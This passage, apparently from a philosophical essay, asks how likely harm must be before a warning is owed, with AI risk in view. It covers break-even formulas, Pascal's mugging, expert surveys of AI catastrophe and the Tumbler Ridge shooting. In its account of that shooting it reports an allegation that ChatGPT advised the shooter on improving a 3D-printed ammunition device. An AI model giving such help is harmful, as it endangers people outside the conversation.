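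Thorstad mainly considers actions that reduce only this century's risk. Suppose an action cuts that risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* / *r*, where *v* is the value of one century of human life, because it secures this century and the chance of later ones. Multiplying the two gives the action's value, *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also shortens the expected future, and these effects cancel exactly. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth one century of human life.

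Averting a danger of a given size is worth less when the background risk is high. For example, if a danger adds a tenth of a percentage point to this century's risk and the total risk is 0.2 per cent, averting it is worth half a century, or 5 billion lives. If the total is 20 per cent, averting it is worth a hundredth as much, or 50 million lives.

The result depends on the risk staying high. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend and will then be safe with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have. Humanity would resemble the first person if the risk were about to fall sharply and stay low. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries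 and then falls to 0.01 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century.

Thorstad doubts that we have good grounds to expect such a fall. He points out that people usually think humanity is in danger because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. He sets aside the suggestion that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. A frontier AI company that appeals to trillions of future lives needs an argument that the dangerous period will end. It doesn't need that argument to decide whether to warn the public, because even on Thorstad's simplest model the people alive today have as much to lose as ever.

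## How likely the harm must be before a warning is owed

People who know of a hazard are rarely certain that it will cause harm. An engineer may have one worrying test result, or an argument she only half believes, and she has to decide whether harm is likely enough that she has a duty to warn.

### The break-even chance

A warning does more good than harm if p × e × N is greater than c + k. Dividing both sides by e × N gives the chance of harm at which the two are equal:

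p* = (c + k) / (e × N).

A warning is worthwhile if *p* is above *p\**, provided that *e* is positive. If a warning would achieve nothing or make matters worse, no chance of harm is high enough to justify it.

Suppose that warning about an AI system would place a burden on the company and everyone else equivalent to losing 10 lives, or $100 million at the exchange rate we used for the medicine system. Suppose also that most people would ignore the warning, so it would avert only 5 per cent of the harm.

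| Lives at stake (*N*) | Lives the warning would save if the harm is coming (*e × N*) | Break-even chance (*p\**) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 5 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 billion | 400 million | 1 in 40 million |

A chance of 1 in 40 million is roughly the chance that a single ticket wins a national lottery.

The formula gives the consequentialist's threshold because it adds *c* to *k*. On Pummer's view, we should use *k* alone to work out when a warning would benefit others. If the company would bear nine of the ten lives' worth of burden, that threshold is 1 in 50,000 when a million lives are at stake. If the probability of harm is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000, the warning would benefit others on balance, and the only question is whether the company's own losses excuse it from giving the warning.

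The title of the philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) is a slogan for the idea that larger harms deserve attention at lower probabilities. Price criticised an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He borrowed Heather Douglas's comparison between an emergency department, which accepts many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court, which accepts some false negatives to avoid convicting the innocent. Price suggested commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper bound on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species.

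His rule concerns when to take a risk seriously, and doing so may require only a few researchers' time. A public warning usually burdens more people, so it is owed only when the chance of harm is higher. A company might be obliged to investigate a possible flaw long before it is obliged to announce it.

### Whether a duty can rest on so small a chance

The simplest argument for acting on small chances relies on averages. Imagine 5,000 separate hazards, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing a million people. Warning about all of them would do as much harm as 50,000 deaths. On average, one hazard would be real, and the warning about it would save 50,000 people. If the chances were any higher, always warning would prevent more harm than it caused.

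Long-run averages are less help with extinction, because humanity cannot live through 40 million such dangers. Defenders of expected value rely instead on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Under this theorem, anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few plausible conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of some measure of how good outcomes are. But the theorem does not specify this measure, so someone could meet its conditions while treating 8 billion deaths as only a little worse than a million. The argument for *p\** therefore also needs the premise that each death makes the outcome worse by the same amount.

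Even people who accept that premise may dislike its implications. In Pascal's mugging, a case that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom retold in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a magical reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, so he asks how likely you think it is that he is telling the truth, and then promises a reward large enough to make up for the low probability. If you maximise expected value and there is no limit to how good a reward could be, you hand over the wallet. An engineer seems to be in the same position if she must risk her career to warn of any scenario in which everyone dies, however unlikely it is.

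Robin Hanson has suggested that the more people someone claims to have in their power, the less we should believe them, since few people can ever decide the fate of so many. This helps against the mugger, who can name a larger number whenever he likes. It applies less to a warner with test results, because the results don't become less credible when more people use the system.

Others would ignore very small chances. In 1777 the Comte de Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and gives it no thought. Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the idea, puts his cut-off at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A warner could ignore a 1 in 40 million chance of extinction under Buffon's cut-off but not under Monton's.

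Whether a hazard falls below a cut-off also depends on how one describes it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster might consist of twenty ways for the disaster to happen, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, and a company could ignore all twenty if each fell below the cut-off. We can prevent this by adding together the chances of outcomes that are about equally bad. But this does not help when different organisations run the risks. If 10,000 organisations each ran an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of the same disaster, each could ignore its own risk, and the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent.

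Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every way of weighing small chances of enormous benefits has an implication that is hard to believe. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each exchange looks like a good one, but after 50,000 of them your chance of living through the night is less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. Either you should accept all the exchanges, or at some point you should refuse a vast improvement because of a minute extra risk, or a series of exchanges can each be for the better without the last ticket being better than the first.

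We can judge most warnings without solving the paradox, because most take little effort to give. Even if a 1 in 40 million chance of extinction hardly justifies a duty to give up a career, a duty to send an email is much easier to defend. In the United States, roughly one ten-mile drive in 8 million ends in a death, and few people think it foolish to fasten a seat belt for one.

Nobody can measure such small chances. Suppose a company calculates that a flaw has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing extinction. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it is wrong, the overall chance is about 1 in a million, which is 40 times the break-even figure. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about the risks of particle physics experiments in *Probing the Improbable* (2010).

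The space shuttle's history shows that a risk stated with confidence can be far too low. As Price recounts, NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed thought the risk was about 1 in 100. The night before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its booster seals, argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers first agreed and then, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The seals failed and seven people died. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two, which is much closer to the engineers' figure.

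The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody knows how likely the harm is. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Someone who uses *p\** can accept this modest version. Stronger versions require precautions whenever we cannot rule out a disaster. Cass Sunstein objects that these versions forbid every option, because precautions have dangers too, as did the warning that halted production of a medicine.

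Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version, in which we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if we cannot assign reliable probabilities, would gain little by taking the risk, and face an unacceptable outcome if things go wrong. This would support many warnings about losing control of AI, because at worst the warnings are expensive and embarrassing. Gardiner also requires the feared outcome to be realistic, but this excludes the mugger only if we can already tell that some chances are too small to matter.

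### Expert estimates of catastrophe from AI

These puzzles matter much less if the chance of catastrophe is several per cent, since few people would ignore a 5 per cent chance of a fatal accident. Many AI experts put the chance of catastrophe in that range or higher.

The most detailed recent estimates come from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five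 years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
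| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10 per cent, and even with them none fell below 5 per cent.

In the table, an outcome counts as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack and no deaths could give the same answer as one who expected a pandemic, so the figures are not the chance that AI kills a million people. We also can't add the figures together, because the risks overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens.

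The averages also don't show how sharply the experts disagreed about the worst outcomes. The 95 per cent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, reflects uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual estimates varied far more widely. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Some had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't.

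Forecasters with good records tend to give lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than AI experts do. In a 2022 tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3 per cent and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions, said 0.38 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though those tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least about 800 million deaths. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

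No one has a record of predicting events like these, so it is unclear which group to trust. For many warnings, the choice makes no difference. If only one in a hundred of the catastrophes in the Delphi study's top category killed a million people, the chance of such an event would still be about 1 in 500, ten times the break-even chance for a million lives. The lowest tournament figure, 0.01 per cent for 800 million deaths, is 400 times the break-even chance of 1 in 4 million. The disagreement matters more for expensive measures, such as halting a project, where *c* and *k* might be thousands of times larger.

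These estimates are for AI as a whole, but a warner usually knows about one flaw in one system. If the chance of extinction from AI is 1 per cent and the flaw accounts for a thousandth of that, then *p* is 1 in 100,000. That is still far above the threshold of 1 in 40 million, but it would be too low if only a million lives were at stake. A survey about extinction risk doesn't justify announcing every minor defect, but a company also cannot dismiss a serious defect as Pascal's mugging when many specialists think the general danger is quite likely.

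### When most warnings are false

If people warn even when the chance of harm is only 1 in 5,000, about 4,999 of every 5,000 such warnings will be followed by no harm. Each warning causes some fear and expense, and may make people less likely to listen to the next one. These effects are all part of *k*.

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on whether false alarms do such damage. About three quarters of those issued in the United States are false, but the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries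 by 14 to 32 per cent.

Simmons and Sutter measured casualties but did not observe whether people ignored sirens. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) later surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Residents did not know how often their local warnings were false. Survey answers are weaker evidence than casualty counts, so false alarms seem likely to have some effect, but its size is uncertain.

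Even a small effect could change the threshold a lot. Suppose a false warning about an AI system makes people 1 percentage point less likely to heed the next warning. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the next one concerns a real danger to 100,000 people, the false warning leads to 0.01 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 100 expected deaths. Adding those to the original 10 raises the break-even chance for a million lives from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 450.

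Astronomers limit this problem by setting a threshold for warnings. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a notification when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. On 29 January 2025 it issued one for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that could have devastated a city, because the chance of an impact in December 2032 had passed 1 per cent. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1 per cent on 18 February and then fell to almost nothing within a week.

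A rise of this kind is normal even when an asteroid is going to miss. Early observations allow a wide range of paths, and the Earth takes up a small part of that range. As astronomers rule out other paths, the Earth takes up a larger share of what remains, so the estimated chance of impact rises until they can rule out an impact as well.

The 1 per cent threshold governs only when the network actively alerts governments. NASA and the European Space Agency already publish much smaller impact chances. By our formula, 1 per cent would seem too high if nothing were disclosed below it. If an impact would kill 100,000 people and a notification would save 90 per cent of them, waiting for 1 per cent makes sense only if the notification does as much harm as 900 deaths. A press release does far less harm than that. More burdensome steps require better evidence, so the recommended threshold for starting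 preparations on the ground is 10 per cent.

The network also published the probability. A 1 per cent estimate can be right even if the harm never happens, so people who understood the notice had no reason to distrust the next one. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) found some support for this approach in an experiment where people decided whether to treat roads against ice. Participants followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when it included the probability of freezing. An AI company could likewise publish minor test results routinely, with its estimate of the danger, and keep urgent warnings for the most serious results. Its estimate would be much rougher than an astronomer's, because no one can calculate how an AI system will behave the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's path.

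### The account OpenAI did not report

A company that monitors its users must also decide how much evidence it needs before calling the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to one of the later lawsuits, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police.

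OpenAI does not dispute any of that. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) describes its policy, which was to contact the police about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning that met this threshold.

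On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counts eight people killed and 27 wounded. OpenAI discovered her second account after the police released her name, and gave it to them.

O'Leary told Solomon that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a means and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June under the new criteria. Osman reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) that Solomon asked the company in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised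 to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the same month, still sets the threshold at an "imminent and credible risk", although the company has changed what evidence it accepts.

What happened inside OpenAI is disputed. The plaintiffs allege that members of the safety team judged the threat credible and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. As Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), thirty complaints filed on 2 September also allege that the global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled them to protect the company's image. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, and denied that politics or public relations played any part.

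British Columbia's suit followed later that month. According to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), it names Altman among the leaders who allegedly rejected the safety team's advice. The province seeks compensation for its spending on emergency response and recovery, and a court order changing how OpenAI detects and responds to threats. It also asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Owen reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

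By November there were 41 suits, and OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. The company argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that the duty California imposes on psychotherapists applies because ChatGPT acted as something like a therapist to Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

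No court has yet decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that they will become public on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. *Mother Jones* had already reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If that is true, OpenAI was more than a bystander, which makes its silence harder to excuse.

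### Was the threshold too high?

We can estimate what threshold OpenAI should have used, with invented figures. Suppose an attack would kill eight people, and a report eight months earlier would have a 1 in 5 chance of preventing it. Then *e* × *N* is 1.6 lives. Suppose also that reporting a harmless user does as much harm as losing a thousandth of a life, because a visit from armed police frightens a troubled teenager and very occasionally leads to serious harm. The burden on OpenAI of making a phone call is negligible. The break-even chance of an attack is then 0.001 / 1.6, or 1 in 1,600.

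"Credible and imminent" seems to demand a far higher chance than 1 in 1,600. But a company that reported everyone at that level would report about 1,600 people for each real attacker, and the burden on each of them might be much greater than we assumed. The plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Users who know that a chat may lead to a police visit may also stop confiding in anyone, as the therapists in *Tarasoff* feared their patients would. If each report does a twentieth as much harm as a death, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 32. Nobody has measured these harms, so it is too early to be confident about the threshold.

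The requirement of imminence is easier to criticise. A death in eight months is as bad as a death tomorrow, so imminence matters mainly as a sign that the danger is real and that there will be no later chance to intervene. OpenAI had reason to doubt it would get a later chance. After it banned the account, it could monitor the user only if its systems detected her return, and they did not.

Hindsight may make the June decision look worse than it was. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended thought that ending had been more likely, and did not notice that knowing it had influenced them. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned whose owners never hurt anyone. The province's claim about one telephone call has the same weakness, because it depends on what the police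 would have done in June with a report of alarming conversations.

If the safety team did advise calling the police in June, as the plaintiffs allege, then the people who had read the conversations thought the danger was serious before anyone knew the outcome. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now report the account is weaker evidence of how serious the danger seemed at the time, because she made it after the shooting and it could reflect hindsight.

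Privacy was a reason for caution, but *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that Canadian and American statutes allow companies to disclose personal information to the authorities in an emergency, though they don't require it. OpenAI could also have protected most of the user's privacy by disclosing only what the police needed, as the court in *Tarasoff* advised therapists to do. Less intrusive steps can have lower thresholds, much as with asteroids. For example, OpenAI already notifies some parents when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs shows signs of acute distress, but doesn't show them the conversations.

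Soon after the shooting, Geist argued for more transparency rather than more reports to the police. Outsiders still know little about how OpenAI applies its threshold. The company announced in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown. Without knowing how many of the people referred turned out to be dangerous, nobody can say whether the threshold is now too low. OpenAI is also challenging an order to give British Columbia's privacy commissioner documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

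Wherever the threshold should have been, OpenAI may have failed by not rechecking accounts it had recently banned. O'Leary dated its work with experts on its criteria to "several months" before her letter, which places that work before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to those accounts, and it has said that it would have reported Van Rootselaar under them.

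## Whether unknown victims have a weaker claim than known ones

The psychologist in *Tarasoff* knew whom his patient wanted to kill, but most warners don't know who the victims will be. Nobody at OpenAI in June 2025 could have named the people who would die in Tumbler Ridge eight months later. An engineer who finds a flaw that will kill 20 patients usually can't say which patients will die. Those 20 are statistical victims, people who will be harmed but whom nobody can yet identify. The formula p × e × N gives their lives the same weight as anyone else's. Many people seem to give them less weight, and some philosophers think this is sometimes right.

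### Do people care more about known victims?

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling remarked that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, a great many strangers will send small donations. He added that hardly anyone will donate on hearing that, without a new sales tax, hospitals will get worse and a few more patients will die.

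Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested this with real money. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some people saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. In the first experiment, with 121 people, the appeal for Rokia raised an average of $2.83 and the statistics raised $1.17. Across the whole experiment, the type of victim explained about 6 per cent of the variation in donations.

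Half of the participants first read a short lesson about how people react more strongly to specific victims. They gave Rokia $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26, so the lesson made people less generous to Rokia without making them noticeably more generous to the statistical victims. In another experiment, with 159 people, Rokia's appeal raised $2.38 on its own but $1.43 when presented with the statistics.

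Rokia had a face and a story, and she was one child rather than millions. Any of these might explain the difference. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had tried to isolate the effect of identification. They asked people to donate towards a house for a needy family, telling some that the charity had already selected the family and others that it would do so later. Neither group learned anything about the family, yet people gave more when the charity had already chosen it.

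Later evidence that people help identified victims more than unidentified ones is much weaker. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about 0.25 per cent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly in appeals for a single victim, such as a photographed child living in poverty. The largest experiment, with 12,802 people, found a correlation of 0.004.

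Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed those results and found signs that studies showing an effect were more likely to be published. After they corrected for this, the correlation was 0.002. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, also ran a new version of the experiments with Rokia. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the new version found no effect, and its margin of error ruled out an effect explaining more than 0.3 per cent of the variation. Another team repeated a well-known Israeli experiment about sick children, this time with 1,835 Americans, and found that giving the children names and pictures made no difference to how much people would donate.

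Both of these newer experiments asked about hypothetical donations, so identification may still affect real ones. There is better evidence for a related effect, compassion fade. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that people help less as the group of victims gets larger. But that effect concerns the number of victims, not whether they are identified.

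Identification alone therefore probably has little effect on the average donor. Americans did send $700,000 in 1987 to "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen down a well in Texas, but we remember such cases because they became famous, and most children in trouble never do. These experiments also studied donors, so they are only indirect evidence about people who know of a hazard and could warn others.

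### The rule of rescue

Rulli and Millum describe how the rule of rescue affected health policy in Oregon. The rule is the tendency to put identifiable people first even when the money would do more good elsewhere. In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. Television coverage of the case caused outrage and helped bring about a reform of the state's health system. But the legislature eventually decided to cover more people rather than pay for expensive procedures for a few.

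Some bioethicists treat the tendency to favour identifiable victims as a moral principle. Rulli and Millum reject it, because they think nobody has explained what makes a person identifiable in a way that matters morally. We don't need to know who someone is to have a duty to rescue them, since we must save a drowning stranger. Being able to see the person and point to them isn't enough either, because visitors to Calcutta can do that with malnourished street children, and most people regard helping those children as charity rather than duty. Rulli and Millum conclude that an "identifiable" victim is just one whose need catches our attention, and that this is no reason to favour anyone.

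The Calcutta example is not decisive, because Singer would say that the visitors are failing in their duty. But the conclusion about salience seems right. Even if an engineer would report a flaw only after seeing a photograph of one customer, the photograph does not create her duty to report it.

Rulli and Millum allow that Coby Howard's doctor might have been right to press for the transplant even if the state was right to refuse it, because doctors have special responsibilities to their own patients. An AI company may similarly owe more to its users than to strangers. But it would owe this to all its users, including those it will identify only after an accident.

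### Ex ante and ex post claims

A better defence of preferring known victims relies on how much danger each person is in. A known victim is often almost certain to die without help, whereas each person a safety measure would protect may face only a small risk. If the strength of a claim depends on how much a person can expect to lose, perhaps each of those people has only a weak claim.

Whether unknown victims have a weaker claim than known ones depends on how we judge claims when the outcome is uncertain. We can judge them *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex post*, by the losses that someone will suffer, whoever that turns out to be. *Summary: Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, an online digest of a working paper by the philosopher Emma Curran, gives an example. Bernard has a fatal disease and needs all five doses of a medicine to survive. Five other people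 are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease unless each receives a dose as a vaccine.

Suppose we can save either Bernard, who will otherwise die, or a group of five people, one of whom will otherwise die, though we don't know which. Judged ex ante, by the risk each person faces, we should save Bernard, because he has a claim against certain death and each of the others has a claim against only a 1 in 5 chance of death. Judged ex post, by the losses people end up suffering, we may choose either option, because one person dies whatever we do and that person's loss is equally bad in either case.

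### Ten patients or 100 million people

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) uses a larger case to argue that people who reject full aggregation should give little weight to catastrophic risks. Arthur, a philanthropist, can fund either a treatment that will almost certainly save the lives of ten patients or research on AI security. The research would halve a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. It would save 0.0000005 × 100 million = 50 lives in expectation, so full aggregation favours it.

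Ex ante, however, the research reduces each person's risk of death by only 1 in 2 million, while the treatment saves each patient from near-certain death. A view that rejects all aggregation therefore favours the patients. Partial aggregation, which adds up claims only when they are close enough in strength, also favours them, unless a claim to avoid such a tiny risk is close enough to a claim to avoid near-certain death.

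Curran argues that a tiny risk of death does not give someone a relevant claim against a stranger who needs saving. The argument uses Voorhoeve's test, on which a claim is relevant only if a person could permissibly protect the same interest of their own rather than save the stranger. In one example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility, and there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him if he crosses. He must cross anyway, so a tiny risk of death is too weak to compete with the child's claim.

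The ex post view does not depend on who in particular will die, so it would favour the research if the 100 million risks were independent, because about 100 people would then die without the research and about 50 with it. But a catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so Curran counts 100 million claims against death and discounts each to 1 in 2 million, the amount by which the research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Arthur can't tell the ten patients that treating them would have led to other deaths, because he is almost certain that it wouldn't have. Curran thinks it would disrespect the patients to let such heavily discounted claims outweigh theirs.

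A defender of the research could decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. One death is relevant to another, so the 100 million claims would count, and together they would outweigh the ten. Curran replies that this method would forbid a new flight path that saved time for huge numbers of passengers if it exposed the one inhabitant of a remote island to a minute risk of being killed by a falling plane. The inhabitant's possible death, however unlikely, would make the passengers' claims irrelevant.

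Curran is not sure we should accept the result. It would also count against many ordinary precautions, such as those against natural disasters. She suggests there may be no consistent moral theory that both permits us to work on such risks and forbids us to let a man die so that a train full of people can arrive on time.

### Ted or 800 New Yorkers

In the main case of *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024), 100 Texans face certain death, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will all die. We can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, which would save 800 lives in expectation. Francis adds that we know everyone involved by name. If we still hesitate to choose the New Yorkers, it is because each of them is in little danger, not because they are anonymous.

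The standard ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans, for much the same reasons as in Curran's case. Francis rejects both views. He argues against the ex ante view with a lottery that will randomly select 800 of the 8 million New Yorkers to die. We can save those 800, or we can save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker faces a risk of only 1 in 10,000, so on the ex ante view we should save Ted. We should even save Ted's left hand rather than a trillion people, if the lottery picked the trillion from a large enough population.

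This also counts against Curran's use of the Harry example. If Harry's duty to cross the road shows that a tiny risk of death is irrelevant when weighed against near-certain death, then on the ex ante view it seems to show that we should save Ted.

Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view, agrees that we should save the 800. As Francis explains, Frick is a pluralist who thinks that claims are only one part of morality. Claims give us reasons of *equity*, which usually favour known victims. But we also have reasons to promote wellbeing, which can favour statistical victims if there are enough of them. Francis objects that we can't just add up the reasons of wellbeing, or enough headaches would outweigh a death. Frick would need a rule that lets many statistical deaths outweigh Ted's but never lets headaches do so. With such a rule, we would already know how to apply partial aggregation to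 risks, and Francis sees no need to add reasons of equity. Frick could still say that reasons of equity explain why it seems better to save Ted than one randomly chosen New Yorker, if it does seem better.

Bastian Steuwer is more willing to accept the ex ante verdict, at least when the lottery is truly random. Francis reports Steuwer's argument that we should describe saving Ted as leaving 8 million people with a small risk, and that describing it as leaving 800 people to die already assumes the ex post view. Francis replies that both descriptions are true. That seems to answer the argument, because 800 people will die if we save Ted, however we describe the choice.

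### Why not judge by the outcome?

Steuwer (2021) argues in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* that nobody has found a version of the ex post view that works with partial aggregation. That view is the obvious alternative if the ex ante view would let 800 people die to save one.

One version counts only the claim of whoever would lose most in each possible outcome. This makes a 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 million people die no more important than the same chance that one person dies, which would be a serious defect in a theory about catastrophes. A more promising version considers everyone's claims in each possible outcome. It needs a rule about which claims are relevant to which, and Steuwer thinks every such rule fails.

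Suppose we compare claims only within each possible outcome. Rescuers heard Anne, a trapped miner, a few seconds ago, and can either dig her out or cure a great many sore throats. There is a minute chance that she has just died. If she has, she has no claim to compete with the sore throats, so they count in that outcome, and enough of them will outweigh Anne's life even though she is almost certainly alive.

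If we instead compare claims across all possible outcomes, a minute chance that Anne is alive would stop us from relieving any number of people's moderate chronic pain. We could avoid this by discounting each claim by its probability before comparing it with the others. But suppose a sinking ship had 10,000 people aboard, and there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one of them is still alive, though we don't know who. Each person then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being alive, and their claim is discounted so heavily that we might abandon the ship to give other people some small benefit. We would not do that if a single known person aboard had a 50 per cent chance of being alive, so discounting brings back the preference for known victims that the ex post view was supposed to remove.

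Francis has a different objection, which begins with a lottery of 100 million tickets. Ninety-nine million people hold one each, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million broken fingers. The ex post view tells us to stop the lottery, because it has a 99 per cent chance of killing someone. But if Bill were the only entrant and had one ticket, we should surely prevent the broken fingers, since every car journey also puts other people at some small risk.

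Bill's risk is the same in both lotteries, so Francis thinks Bill's claim should be equally strong in both. The same is true of every other entrant, so no one in the first lottery has a strong claim. The ex post view produces a strong claim only by adding together the small risks of many people, the kind of addition that opponents of full aggregation usually reject.

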